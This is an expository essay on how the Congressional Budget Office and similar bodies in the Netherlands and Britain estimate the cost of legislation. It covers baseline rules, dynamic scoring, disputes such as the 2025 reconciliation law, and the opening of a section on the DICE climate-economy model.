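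The arithmetic that follows may be very simple. The Railway Safety Act of 2023 would have set up a fund to reimburse communities for dealing with spills of hazardous materials. From transport records, CBO estimated about 80 spills a year and an average response cost of about $230,000:

yearly response cost = 80 × $230,000 = $18.4 million

CBO expected most spills to cost less than the average and a few to cost several times more. In a made-up example, 79 spills at $100,000 each and one at $10.5 million would also total $18.4 million. In a year when all 80 spills cost $100,000, the total would be $8 million, and the estimate would look much too high even though the analysts had the odds right.

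If the bill changes the tax code, CBO must use figures from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, a separate congressional body. Reviewers at several levels check the draft estimate, partly for consistency with the baseline and with earlier estimates. CBO then sends the estimate to the bill's sponsor and the committees concerned and posts it online, with a section explaining its basis. The Budget Committees decide whether the bill breaks a budget rule.

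CBO has a large computer model for some subjects, but Congress often proposes things that nobody has tried. In the House Budget Committee's *CBO Oversight* (2018), the former CBO director Douglas Holtz-Eakin recalled having to estimate the cost of federal terrorism insurance when the type of attack, the place and the weapon were all unknown. "Models inform your judgment, but scoring is ultimately a judgment exercise", he told the committee. The impersonal calculation that Porter described is therefore only part of the job.

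CBO nevertheless publishes a single figure, usually near the middle of the likely range. Joyce defends this practice, though he sees almost no chance that the figure will be exactly right. Congress cannot easily enforce a spending limit against a bill that costs "somewhere between X and Y". Supporters would also quote the low end of any range and opponents the high end. But a single figure makes a rough judgement look precise.

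### Rules that settle arguments in advance

CBO cannot choose many of the assumptions people might dispute. It traces its estimating rules to several budget laws, the rules of both chambers, a 1967 presidential commission, and agreements with the Budget Committees and the White House budget office. Congress fixed many of these rules before anyone knew which party's bills they would hurt.

The current-law baseline is the best example, because Congress has also dictated where it must depart from current law. A 1985 statute tells CBO to assume that most large spending programmes will continue after they expire, and that the government will pay certain benefits in full even when the funds behind them run dry. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) lists what these instructions add to the deficits projected for 2026 to 2035, leaving out interest:

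- Continuing expired programmes adds $1.8 trillion of spending, of which $1.1 trillion is for food assistance.
- Paying benefits in full adds $1.7 trillion, mostly for Social Security pensions.
- Continuing certain expiring fuel, vehicle and air-travel taxes brings in $0.4 trillion.

Together these come to 1.8 + 1.7 − 0.4 = $3.1 trillion. The pension item shows how much the baseline can differ from the law. CBO expects the pension trust fund to run out in 2033, after which the law would allow payments about a quarter smaller than promised, but the baseline includes the full payments. Few people believe Congress would let pensions fall by a quarter overnight, so the instruction to assume full payments probably makes the baseline more realistic, but it also hides a shortfall that Congress has not closed.

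Projecting annual appropriations also requires a rule, because Congress grants them for one year at a time. CBO must assume that they continue and grow with inflation. Without this rule, the projected deficits would be tens of trillions of dollars smaller and of little use for predicting how much the government will borrow.

CBO uses a rougher method for regulations. When the administration formally proposes a rule, CBO typically puts 50 percent of its estimated effect into the baseline. If a proposed rule would save $10 billion, the baseline includes $5 billion of savings, then the full $10 billion once the rule is final. If officials have only talked about the idea, the baseline includes nothing. The $5 billion will almost certainly be wrong, since the rule will either take effect or not. But CBO's staff do not have to judge how serious the president is about the rule, and they score a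 bill to block it as costing $5 billion whichever party proposes it.

Elected politicians chose many of the rules for CBO's estimates, and CBO's staff choose the parameters, such as the number of spills. This division protects the staff from some accusations of bias, but it does not make the rules neutral in their effects. Natasha Sarin, a law professor who served in the Treasury under President Biden, argues in *Broken Budgeting* (2025) that the rules work against public investment. Her example is a plan for universal preschool, which CBO priced at $109 billion over a decade. An estimate usually covers ten years, and a three-year-old will not have a job by then, so the estimate includes the cost but not any later gain in earnings.

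Joyce accepts much of this complaint. He notes that a treatment that keeps people alive longer may look bad in an estimate because those people then use more publicly funded health care. But he argues that Congress should weigh the benefits itself. If CBO had to put a dollar value on them, it would come close to recommending policies. Rivlin considers the refusal to recommend policies her most important contribution to the agency's credibility.

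### Contradicting presidents

In Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at 40* (2015), Joyce names a few occasions that made CBO's reputation, all of them responses to presidential proposals. The earliest was in 1977, when President Carter promised that his energy plan would cut oil imports by 4.5 million barrels a day by 1985. CBO estimated a cut of no more than 3.6 million, and Rivlin called in reporters to announce it. Cahill notes in *The Congressional Budget Office*, a review of Joyce's history of the agency, that she had already accused the Ford administration of exaggerating government spending to justify cuts. Within two years she had angered a Republican White House and a Democratic one. When officials in the Reagan administration later wanted to remove her, Pete Domenici, a Republican senator, stopped them.

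The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) faced its hardest test with President Clinton's health plan. In February 1993, Clinton praised CBO before both houses of Congress as "closer to right than previous Presidents have been". His Health Security Act would have guaranteed insurance to everyone. Employers would have had to pay part of their workers' premiums, and most people under 65 would have bought coverage through regional purchasing bodies called health alliances. CBO had to estimate the plan's effect on the deficit and decide whether the money passing through the alliances belonged in the federal budget.

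The administration expected its health proposal to reduce the deficit by about $60 billion from 1995 to 2000. CBO's *An Analysis of the Administration's Health Proposal*, published in February 1994, projected an increase of more than $70 billion. For 2000 alone, the administration projected a reduction of $38 billion and CBO an increase of $10 billion (Congressional Research Service 1994). Subsidies to employers explained about half of that gap. CBO expected higher premiums. It also expected low-wage workers to become concentrated in the firms that qualified for subsidies, an effect the administration had not explicitly allowed for.

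CBO was not hostile to the plan. It called the difference between the estimates small compared with the uncertainty of rebuilding a seventh of the economy. It projected that by 2004 the plan would have almost no effect on the deficit and would cut national health spending by $150 billion, and it thought the plan might reduce the deficit in the long run.

The ruling on the alliances did more political damage. The administration regarded the premiums as private payments. It saw an order to buy insurance as no different from an order that companies fit safety equipment, the cost of which the government does not record as a tax. CBO replied that the plan would create a federal entitlement and force people to pay for it, with the alliances acting mainly as agents of the federal government. It concluded that the premiums should count as federal receipts but be shown separately in the budget, as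 Social Security is. Opponents could now cite a neutral source when they described the plan as an enormous new government programme.

No rule had settled this question. CBO consulted the 1967 commission's report and past practice, found no definite answer in either, and urged Congress to decide by law. Until Congress did, CBO had to use its own judgement on the most sensitive point in the debate.

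The Los Angeles Times' *CBO Director Fiercely Adheres to Nonpartisan Course* (1994) describes the reaction. A White House aide called it "nuts" that "budget wonks" should turn a national debate into an argument about accounting, while a senior Democratic aide in the Senate spoke of "stunning bravery". The director, Robert Reischauer, was a Democrat, and a friend said he strongly favoured health reform. He usually told committees he was pleased to appear before them, but this time he said he had "a great sense of foreboding" about how people would use his words. Clinton dismissed the deficit estimate as "a Washington policy wonk deal".

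Congress never passed the plan, and the newspaper credited CBO with seriously damaging it. According to Cahill's summary, Joyce accepts that the ruling helped the plan's opponents but thinks Clinton did more harm by insisting on a complete bill of his own design. Cahill objects that Joyce's book leaves out the views of members of Congress, who would know best what changed their minds. This is a good objection, and we cannot tell from this case how much power a score has over a bill.

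Democrats went on treating CBO's numbers as binding when they next attempted health reform, even though its ruling had embarrassed Clinton. This is better evidence of CBO's legitimacy than praise from Republicans, who had an obvious reason to applaud the ruling. President Obama announced in 2009 that he would not sign a bill that added to the deficit, which in practice left the measurement to CBO. CBO had prepared by publishing a guide in December 2008 to how it would treat the main elements of any health bill, so the drafters knew most of the rules before they started.

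### Policies written for the score

People who know a rule may also be tempted to exploit it. According to Joyce, many provisions of the Affordable Care Act took their final form because the drafters knew how CBO would score them. One was the CLASS Act, a voluntary insurance scheme for long-term care. Members would have to pay premiums for five years before they could claim, so the scheme would collect far more than it paid out within the ten-year window. CBO estimated that it would reduce deficits by about $70 billion over the decade but warned that it would add to them later. *Gaming the Congressional Budget Office* (Saldin, 2014) notes that even firm supporters of the health law came to admit that the scheme was indefensible. The Obama administration abandoned it in 2011, before anyone had enrolled.

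The estimate contained no mistake of calculation. The trouble lay in the length of the window, which the drafters knew in advance.

Since 1986 the CPB has offered to cost Dutch parties' manifestos before every election. A party that accepts has to turn its promises into specific measures, with amounts and dates. The bureau checks whether the measures are feasible and calculates their effects against the same baseline for all parties. It shows each party its provisional results in confidence, and the party may still make changes. Shortly before the vote, the bureau publishes all the parties' results together, including the effects on the budget, household incomes and employment.

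Three parties took part in 1986 and ten in 2012. The exercise suits a country where no party wins a majority, because parties negotiating a coalition already have comparable figures for one another's plans. It also makes promising tax cuts, higher spending and a balanced budget at the same time harder.

Critics charge that the parties now design their programmes to score well in the bureau's model. In the bureau's calculations, tax credits for working parents or lower benefits draw more people into work, and those people eventually find jobs. A party that wants a good employment figure therefore has a reason to include such measures, even ones it would not otherwise have considered. It gains less from a reform whose effects are hard to measure or take thirty years to appear. Parties can revise their programmes after seeing provisional results, which makes it easier to improve their scores.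 This does not prove that the costings make policy worse, since a party may also use the revision to drop a promise that does not work. But the bureau's assumptions do influence what the parties propose, and voters see only the finished manifesto.

Parties can also refuse to have their programmes costed. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom did not submit its programme in 2023 and won more seats than any other party. It stayed out again in October 2025 and tied for first place in seats with the liberal party D66, which had taken part. Evidently many voters do not care about the costings, which constrain only the parties whose voters do.

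### The British budget without a forecast

In September 2022 the new British prime minister, Liz Truss, and her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year in what became known as the mini-budget. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had given Kwarteng a draft forecast on his first day in office and offered to update it for his plans, but he published the mini-budget without a forecast.

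The pound fell to a record low against the dollar within days, and the interest rate on government bonds rose so fast that the Bank of England had to intervene to protect pension funds. Kwarteng lost his job after five weeks, his successor cancelled most of the tax cuts, and Truss resigned.

We cannot tell how much of the sell-off the missing forecast caused. Investors were also reacting to the size of the tax cuts, an expensive energy subsidy announced two weeks earlier, and rising interest rates around the world, and pension funds had to sell bonds when prices dropped. Still, the government had withheld the document that would have shown how much it planned to borrow, so investors had to guess. The OBR has no power to stop a budget, but ignoring it was expensive for a government that needed to borrow from people who trusted the office more than the chancellor.

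A later government acted on that lesson in 2024 by passing a law that lets the OBR publish its own assessment whenever ministers announce large permanent tax or spending measures without asking for a forecast.

On 26 November 2025, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) accidentally made its full report on the budget available online about forty minutes before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, began her speech, because of faults in how it had set up its website. Its chairman, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week. The report's productivity forecast was a more lasting source of argument. The OBR had lowered its assumption for yearly productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1 percent, and that one change reduced expected tax revenue in 2029–30 by about £16 billion. Nobody can observe future productivity, and the OBR had been too optimistic about it for years. The government accepted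 the lower figure but arranged for the OBR to judge the fiscal targets once a year instead of twice, so that small revisions would cause fewer emergency measures.

### Why trust survives errors

CBO publishes the errors in its budget projections every year. In *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025*, CBO (2026) finds that its revenue projections for the budget year, which begins a few months after the spring baseline, have missed by about 6 percent on average since 1983, counting overestimates and underestimates alike. On revenues of $5.2 trillion, a 6 percent error is more than $300 billion. The average error is 3 percent for payroll taxes and 18 percent for corporate income taxes.

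CBO's most striking error for 2025 was in customs duties. It had projected $76 billion, but the government collected $195 billion because President Trump raised tariffs soon after taking office. By agreement with the Budget Committees, CBO leaves a new policy out of the baseline until the administration has taken a clear, official and public step towards it. A forecaster who took Trump's campaign promises seriously could have come closer, but to do the same, CBO would have had to announce before the inauguration which promises it expected him to keep.

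Even excluding customs duties, CBO's June 2024 revenue projection was 4 percent too low, mainly because people paid more income tax than expected. CBO still counts the tariff revenue among its errors because it cannot always separate the effects of policy changes from other sources of error.

Other errors have had larger consequences. In 2001 CBO projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion over ten years, which helped to justify President George W. Bush's tax cuts. The surpluses never came, partly because of the tax cuts. CBO erred in the opposite direction when it projected that a new drug benefit for the elderly would cost $550 billion over a decade. It later found that this estimate was about $200 billion too high.

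In the Brookings discussion, Joyce attributes the agency's survival to CBO's effort to be wrong "in as consistent a manner as possible". Legislators often need to know which plan costs more. If analysts overstate every plan by a fifth, a $100 billion plan appears to cost $120 billion and a $200 billion plan $240 billion, so the ranking is still correct. Holtz-Eakin makes the same point by saying that scoring is not forecasting. This defence works only for errors that the plans share. If analysts overstate the cheaper plan by 150 percent and get the other one right, a Congress trying to save money will pick the more expensive plan, however consistent the method.

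CBO's authority also depends on the alternatives. The Los Angeles Times judged in 1994 that CBO's forecasts had often been far off but were still consistently better than the White House's. A legislator who distrusts CBO would have to rely on the president's staff, a lobby group or a private guess.

Outsiders can check CBO's work with much more material than the first readers of *The Limits to Growth* had. In 2025 the agency testified at five hearings, answered 37 written questions from members and released 51 data files, according to CBO's *Transparency at CBO* (2026). It also publishes code for some of its models and compares its projections with those of other forecasters. But outsiders cannot rerun everything. Preliminary estimates for unpublished bills stay confidential, though they may determine a bill's contents before the public sees it. Rivlin told the House committee in 2018 that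 documenting a new method so that others can reproduce it takes staff away from the next estimate.

Cost estimates for individual bills influence legislation the most regularly, but they are also the hardest to test afterwards. Most of the bills never become law. Those that do usually change an existing programme, and nobody can separate the spending caused by the change from what would have been spent anyway. Congress therefore cannot have learned to trust these estimates mainly by seeing them proved right. Sarin thinks legislators rely on them because they trust the estimators not to favour either side.

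Rivlin doubted that neutrality and skill were enough for an advisory office to survive. She compared CBO with the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science from the 1970s. That office had an able director, a well-qualified staff, widely read reports and support in both parties, but Congress closed it in 1995. She thought CBO survived because the Constitution gives Congress power over taxing and spending, and Congress cannot use that power against a president if the only figures come from the president's staff.

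## Fights over budget baselines and growth effects, 1995 to 2026

Supporters of tax cuts have long objected to two conventions in Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates. They think an estimate should include the growth that a tax cut produces, and that extending an existing tax cut should not count as a new cost. In January 1995, soon after Republicans won control of both chambers, the Budget Committees held a joint hearing that covered growth effects, and Congress has argued about growth effects ever since. The treatment of expiring tax cuts attracted less attention until 2025, when it changed the official cost of one bill by $3.8 trillion.

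### Adding growth to an estimate

Suppose a tax cut would cost $1,000 billion over a decade in which gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, totals $360 trillion. Suppose too that the government collects 18 percent of any extra output as revenue:

revenue regained = total GDP × rise in output × 0.18

The conventional estimate of the tax cut's cost is $1,000 billion, whatever its effect on output. If the tax cut raises output by 0.1 percent, the government recovers about $65 billion in revenue, and the dynamic estimate is $935 billion. If it raises output by 0.5 percent, the government recovers about $324 billion, and the dynamic estimate is $676 billion. The tax cut would have to raise output by about 1.5 percent to pay for itself.

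Conventional estimates already include many changes in behaviour. *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (Lynch and Gravelle 2023) gives the example of a higher corporate tax rate. Companies would borrow more, because the tax code taxes returns on debt more lightly than returns on equity. A conventional estimate includes the revenue lost through this extra borrowing, but not the revenue lost if companies also invest less and the economy produces less as a result.

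The formula above leaves out the government's own borrowing costs. If the tax cut also raises the average interest rate on $30 trillion of federal debt by 0.05 percentage points, the government pays $15 billion more a year, or $150 billion over the decade. With a growth effect of 0.1 percent, the dynamic estimate becomes 1,000 − 65 + 150 = $1,085 billion, more than the conventional estimate.

### Why the models disagree

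In 2014 the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), who estimate the revenue effects of tax bills, analysed a plan to rewrite the tax code. They found that it would raise output by 0.1 to 1.6 percent, depending on the model and its settings. In the example above, growth in that range would recover between $65 billion and $1,037 billion in revenue, so the tax cut could cost nearly the full amount or pay for itself.

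JCT uses three kinds of model:

- In the growth model, statistical estimates determine how much people work and save after a tax change. The model also includes demand, so a tax cut can put unemployed people to work by increasing spending.
- In the overlapping-generations model, people of different ages plan their work and spending over a whole lifetime. The model has no unemployment, so extra spending cannot create jobs.
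- In the third model, which economists call dynamic stochastic general equilibrium, people plan as though they would live for ever, although some of them cannot borrow or save. Early versions had no unemployment either.

CBO has a growth model and a life-cycle model that resemble the first two, and a separate short-term model of demand. If the people in a model plan far ahead, the modeller has to decide how the government will eventually pay for a tax cut, because people who expect higher taxes later behave differently from people who expect lower spending. Modellers must also decide how much interest rates depend on American borrowing and how much on world markets.

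CBO (2026) describes its calculations for that year's estimate of the 2025 tax law. For the first years it uses a simple equation:

change in output = first-round spending × demand multiplier

Suppose the government makes a single payment of $100 billion to households, and 40 percent (a made-up share) goes to people who cannot borrow or save. CBO assumes that these people spend all of it and that everyone else spends two cents of each extra dollar of lifetime income. First-round spending is therefore 40 + (60 × 0.02) = $41.2 billion. CBO's central multiplier over the first year is 1.15, which gives about $47 billion of extra output. Over two years, the multiplier falls to 0.50 and the extra output to about $21 billion, because the Federal Reserve is likely to respond to the extra demand. CBO's low and high multipliers for the first year are 0.38 and 1.90, which would give $16 billion and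 $78 billion.

The long-run effects depend more on how many people work and how much companies invest. The 2025 law requires more recipients of food assistance to work to keep their benefits. CBO started from research that included a study of childless adults in Virginia just under and just over 50, the age at which the work requirement used to end. The research suggested that a requirement increases work by 4 percent. CBO chose a slightly lower figure, partly because some people affected by the new law have children and would lose a smaller share of their income if they did not comply. CBO used the evidence carefully, but another careful analyst could have made a larger adjustment or none.

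Estimators also have to combine the models. For the 2025 law, CBO used only the short-term model for 2025 and 2026, gave it weights of 75, 50 and 25 percent over the next three years, and used only the growth model after that. For the 2017 tax law, JCT gave 40 percent weight to its growth model, 40 percent to its overlapping generations model and 20 percent to a third model. A year later, it kept the growth model at 40 percent and gave the other two 30 percent each. Lynch and Gravelle suggest the estimators could justify such weights in more detail.

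### House rules since 1997

In 1997 the House began to allow dynamic estimates of major tax bills, for information only. From 2003 it required an analysis of economic effects for every tax bill that its tax-writing committee approved. The Joint Committee on Taxation gave general conclusions and sometimes ranges, and considered many of the bills too small to analyse. It published five such analyses in twelve years.

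The House changed the rule again in 2015. The new version required dynamic estimates only for major bills, but it covered changes to benefit programmes as well as taxes, so CBO had to produce dynamic estimates too. A bill is major if its gross budget effect reaches 0.25 percent of GDP in any year, or if certain committee leaders designate it as major. The rule does not cover annual appropriations, so a research budget gets no credit for growth under it. Democrats dropped the rule when they took control of the House in 2019, and Republicans restored it in 2023. The dispute does not follow party lines perfectly, since an earlier Democratic majority left the 2003 rule in place for four years.

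From 2015 the estimators also gave a single figure instead of a range, which made dynamic estimates easier to use but harder to check. JCT published the weight it gave each model but not each model's result, and it stopped showing how the estimate changed if people responded more or less strongly to taxes. Legislators reading the 2017 estimate could no longer see how much it depended on the estimators' assumptions, as they could with the 2014 analysis.

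As of 2023, when Lynch and Gravelle reviewed the practice, Congress had used dynamic estimates only as information and never to decide whether a bill broke a budget rule.

### The case for more dynamic estimates, and the case against

Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024), in *Dynamic Scoring*, argue for considering wider use of the method, one policy area at a time. Douglas Elmendorf is a former director of CBO, Glenn Hubbard was chief economic adviser to President George W. Bush, and Heidi Williams is a consultant to CBO who later helped coordinate its paper on the 2025 law. They see no economic reason for the current line between the behavioural responses that conventional estimates include and those they leave out. For example, a change in a benefit programme may lead someone both to stop claiming and to work longer hours, but a conventional estimate counts only the first response.

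Elmendorf and his co-authors' most striking example is immigration. If Congress admits more highly skilled workers, the conventional method leaves out the budgetary effect of the larger population. They find that this omitted effect is much larger than everything the estimate includes, and has the opposite sign. CBO had already made an exception for some immigration bills, including large ones in 2006 and 2013, because holding the economy fixed would have meant ignoring one of the bills' main effects.

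Opponents of counting growth effects object first that the estimates are uncertain. Lynch and Gravelle quote the economist Gregory Mankiw, who wrote that because reasonable people disagree about models and parameters, the results "will always be controversial". Opponents see holding GDP fixed for every bill as at least consistent. They also fear that politicians will press for favourable growth assumptions and that CBO will lose credibility. Elmendorf and his co-authors answer that the effects now left out are not necessarily more uncertain than those included, and that CBO also loses credibility when it ignores responses that everyone expects.

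That answer is convincing where researchers have studied a response many times, and weaker elsewhere. In 2015 CBO looked at three ways of cutting food assistance and found that, without detailed analysis, it could not tell whether some of them would make people work more or less. A dynamic estimate of such a bill might therefore be uninformative.

The practical objection, that dynamic estimates take too long, is harder to answer. Elmendorf and his co-authors accept that Congress would have to wait longer for them. Of about 2,700 estimates that CBO published between 2019 and January 2024, very few were large enough for the House rule to require a dynamic estimate. President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act easily exceeded the threshold, but the House approved it on 22 May 2025, almost four weeks before the dynamic estimate appeared.

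Including economic effects raised the bill's estimated cost, which disappointed anyone who had expected growth to reduce it. The conventional estimate was $2.4 trillion over ten years, before interest. Growth would offset $85 billion of that, according to *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*, a post by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits. But higher interest rates would add $441 billion to payments on the existing debt (Fortune, 2025), bringing the dynamic estimate to about $2.8 trillion.

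### One bill and two baselines

Most of the bill's cost came from extending tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017. Many of them were due to expire at the end of 2025, and CBO must assume in its baseline that expiring tax cuts will expire on schedule.

For example, a tax might bring in $90 billion a year because of a temporary cut, and $100 billion once the cut ends. Extending the cut would keep revenue at $90 billion a year. That costs $10 billion a year against a current-law baseline, which assumes that the cut ends on schedule, but nothing against a current-policy baseline, which assumes that it continues.

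Senate Republicans needed a low official cost to use reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the sixty votes most bills need. Congress's budget resolution let the Finance Committee, which wrote the tax section, add at most $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, senators can also object to provisions that would increase deficits after that period, which makes permanent tax cuts difficult to pass.

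CBO published two estimates of the Senate's text within two days, and the baseline made the difference:

| Effect on deficits, 2025 to 2034 | CBO's January 2025 baseline | Budget Committee chairman's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Committee's section | Increase of nearly $3.5 trillion | Decrease of $0.3 trillion |
| Whole bill | Increase of nearly $3.3 trillion | Decrease of $0.5 trillion |

Both figures for the finance section appear in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, a letter from CBO's director, Phillip Swagel (2025), to Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee. Swagel confirmed that, measured against CBO's baseline, the section would add more than $1.5 trillion to deficits and would also increase them after 2034. A footnote adds that, measured against the chairman's baseline, the section would decrease deficits by $0.3 trillion and would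 not increase them after 2034. For the whole bill, the increase comes from the estimate reported in *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says* (Dillard, 2025), and the decrease comes from CBO's tables using the chairman's baseline (CBO, 2025).

JCT had estimated the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 law, and the estimators moved that cost from the bill to the baseline without changing their view of how taxpayers would behave.

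Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, made that choice and had two legal grounds for it. The budget resolution gave him authority to adjust the baseline for current tax policy. Under Section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, the Budget Committees' estimates also determine spending and revenue levels when Congress enforces its budget rules. The committees normally adopt CBO's figures, but the law does not require it. John Thune, the Republican leader, relied on Section 312, according to The Hill's *CBO says tax piece of GOP megabill could violate Senate Byrd Rule*. Republican senators upheld Graham's authority in a party-line vote, and the bill became law on 4 July.

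Graham argued that extending the tax cuts merely continued existing policy and so did not add to the deficit. This argument has some force, because CBO's baseline already assumes that most large spending programmes will continue, so renewing one unchanged costs nothing relative to the baseline. It is reasonable to ask why an expiring tax cut should be different. Democrats had made similar exceptions in their 2010 pay-as-you-go law, which let Congress extend some middle-class tax cuts without making up for the lost revenue.

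Merkley called the current-policy baseline a "budget gimmick" in the Senate Budget Committee's *Merkley Statement on CBO's 30-Year Budget Projection*. The best argument on his side is that the baseline can leave most of a tax cut's cost out of the official estimates. Suppose Congress passes a tax cut of $10 billion a year for five years, which is estimated to cost $50 billion. It then extends the cut for ten years, and under a current-policy baseline the extension is estimated to cost nothing. The government loses $150 billion over fifteen years, but the official estimates add up to $50 billion. A Congress that expects to use this baseline later can therefore make any tax cut look cheaper by giving it an early end date.

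The comparison with spending is also inexact. Congress set the rule for spending programmes long in advance, while Graham adjusted the baseline for one set of tax cuts in a bill that his own party was trying to pass. CBO also typically reports what extending a programme would cost under current law, so readers can see the amount that the baseline leaves out. They could see it for the tax cuts in 2025 too, because CBO published both estimates. Graham's power to decide which figure counted was enough, so he did not have to discredit CBO's analysts or hide their figures.

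The new law also contains temporary tax cuts, including those for tips, overtime pay and older people, most of which end after 2028. If Congress made all the law's temporary measures permanent, the cost through 2034 would rise from $4.1 trillion to more than $5.6 trillion, including interest, according to CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*. If Congress used a current-policy baseline again, extending the temporary tax cuts could again count as costing nothing.

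### Rival estimates

While CBO was scoring the bill, the president's own economists published much more favourable figures. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) predicted that GDP would be 4.6 to 4.9 percent higher after four years. It estimated that growth from the tax provisions would reduce deficits by $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion over ten years. The council then added as much as $3.7 trillion from growth due to deregulation and energy policy, along with tariff revenue and cuts in annual spending, for a total reduction of $8.5 trillion to $11.1 trillion. About $5 trillion of that total came from the tariffs and spending cuts, which did not depend on the bill's effect on growth.

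The council measured growth against a future in which the 2017 tax cuts expire, while the Senate measured cost against one in which they continue. Anyone who combined the two estimates would count the growth from extending the tax cuts but not the cost.

In February 2026, seven months after the president signed the law, CBO published a dynamic estimate of it as enacted. CBO projected that GDP would be 0.7 percent higher on average through 2034. Growth would reduce deficits by $280 billion, but higher interest rates would increase them by $405 billion, adding a net $125 billion to the conventional cost estimate of $4.1 trillion. The choice of baseline had changed the bill's estimated cost by about thirty times that net amount.

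CRFB compared CBO's figure with those of the White House and four research groups: the Tax Foundation, the Tax Policy Center, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the Budget Lab at Yale.

| Estimator | Change in deficits through 2034 from the law's economic effects |
|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | Decrease of $2.1 trillion |
| Tax Foundation | Decrease of $1 trillion |
| Tax Policy Center | Increase of $100 billion |
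| CBO | Increase of $125 billion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Increase of $420 billion, excluding interest |
| Budget Lab at Yale | Increase of $1.6 trillion |

The Tax Foundation projects that the law will raise long-run output by 0.7 percent, almost the same growth as CBO expects. Their budget estimates still differ by more than $1 trillion, largely because the Tax Foundation leaves out the effect of government debt on interest rates and growth. It also analysed only the law's main tax provisions.

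The growth effect in the White House estimate is several times larger than anyone else's, and CRFB calls the estimate "far outside of the mainstream". The other groups disagree on whether the economic effects help or hurt the budget. Even if they agreed, that would not prove them right, because they draw on much of the same research.

Supporters of the law have since pointed to tax receipts. In August 2026, after CBO raised its estimate of revenue other than tariffs by $50 billion, House Budget Committee chairman Jodey Arrington credited the law's tax cuts in the committee's *New CBO Report Highlights Revenue Gains from One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026). The increase is less than 1 percent of the $5.6 trillion in total revenue that CBO had projected in February for the year, and CBO's revenue projections often miss by more than that for other reasons. The revision therefore cannot show whether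 the law will raise output by 0.7 percent or by nearly 5 percent.

### Proposals to audit or bypass CBO

Some Republicans concluded that CBO needed closer supervision. At a hearing in November 2025, members pressed Swagel on the benefits of an independent audit (House Budget Committee, *Top Moments*, 2025). Two House bills, H.R. 2666 and H.R. 2524, are part of a wider effort to have outsiders audit CBO or let Congress use private estimates. In January 2026 a House member introduced a resolution to remove Swagel. Either chamber can dismiss the director on its own, but Swagel was still in office when CBO issued its quarterly report in April.

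An audit could be useful if the auditors checked CBO's data and code and compared past estimates with actual results. The audit could not settle how much weight a growth model deserves or how strongly people will respond to a new work requirement. If Congress chose the auditors after an unwelcome estimate, the losing side would have good reason to doubt their findings.

Private estimates would give Congress more opinions, and the range of results for the 2025 law shows how useful those can be. But it would be dangerous to let the majority choose which estimate to use for enforcing budget rules. On the 2025 law, it could have chosen among estimates from four research groups, which ranged from a gain of $1 trillion to a loss of $1.6 trillion. Holding all bills to one estimator's assumptions at least prevents Congress from changing the assumptions with each bill.

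The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, supports a milder approach. It favours a proposal to make CBO's director testify to both Budget Committees every year, and says Congress should give the agency the resources to keep up with its work.

On 31 March 2026, CBO had a queue of 282 cost estimates in preparation, nearly all for bills that a committee had already approved, according to its April quarterly report (CBO 2026). The bills ranged from a national law on carrying concealed guns to the removal of restrictions on a plot of land in Paducah, Kentucky. CBO had published 263 estimates in the previous three months, so at that pace the queue was a little more than three months' work. Some bills probably wait much longer, because CBO also has to estimate bills that leaders are about to bring to a vote.

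Large bills lengthen the wait for estimates. In 2025 CBO agreed with the Budget Committees to concentrate its analysts on the reconciliation bill, and to save time it considered court rulings and administrative decisions only up to 10 April. CBO asked Congress for $75.8 million for the 2026 budget year, an increase of 8.2 percent. Without more analysts at CBO, Congress would wait longer for ordinary estimates if it demanded dynamic ones for many more bills.

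## Climate-economy models and the assumptions that drive them, from 1990

Carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet in a century, so economists who want to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided need a model that runs much longer than the ten years most budget estimates cover. Around 1990 William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who had criticised Forrester's world model for its lack of data, built one called DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). It became the best-known integrated assessment model and helped earn him a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics.

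In *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling*, Nordhaus (2011) traces the DICE model to the energy models of the 1970s, which projected demand for fuel but left out carbon dioxide. He and a few co-authors have always chosen DICE's assumptions, with research grants but no official mandate. They publish the equations and the code.

### From output to damage and back

Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, set out the latest version of DICE, which they revised again, mainly in its treatment of risk, before a journal published it in 2024. The model treats the world as a single economy and moves forward five years at a time. Each step begins with output:

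gross output = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, L is the population, and A is productivity. With these exponents, 10 percent more capital yields about 3 percent more output.

Output causes emissions:

industrial emissions = σ × gross output × (1 − μ)

Here σ (sigma) is the carbon dioxide released per unit of output, and μ (mu) is the share of emissions that climate policy eliminates. In 2020 σ is 0.291 tonnes per $1,000, so a world output of about $130 trillion would release about 38 billion tonnes if nobody tried to cut emissions. DICE also adds other greenhouse gases and emissions from land use.

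Oceans and plants absorb some of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but they absorb a smaller share as emissions accumulate. In one comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models, 30 percent of a sudden release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a release of 5,000 billion tonnes.

A higher concentration traps more heat. In DICE, doubling the concentration eventually warms the world by 3 °C, though the oceans delay much of the warming. The model then converts warming into economic damage with one line, the damage function:

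share of output lost = 0.003467 × T²

T is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. At 3 °C the world loses about 3.1 percent of its output, or roughly $4 trillion a year out of $130 trillion. At 6 °C it loses 12.5 percent.

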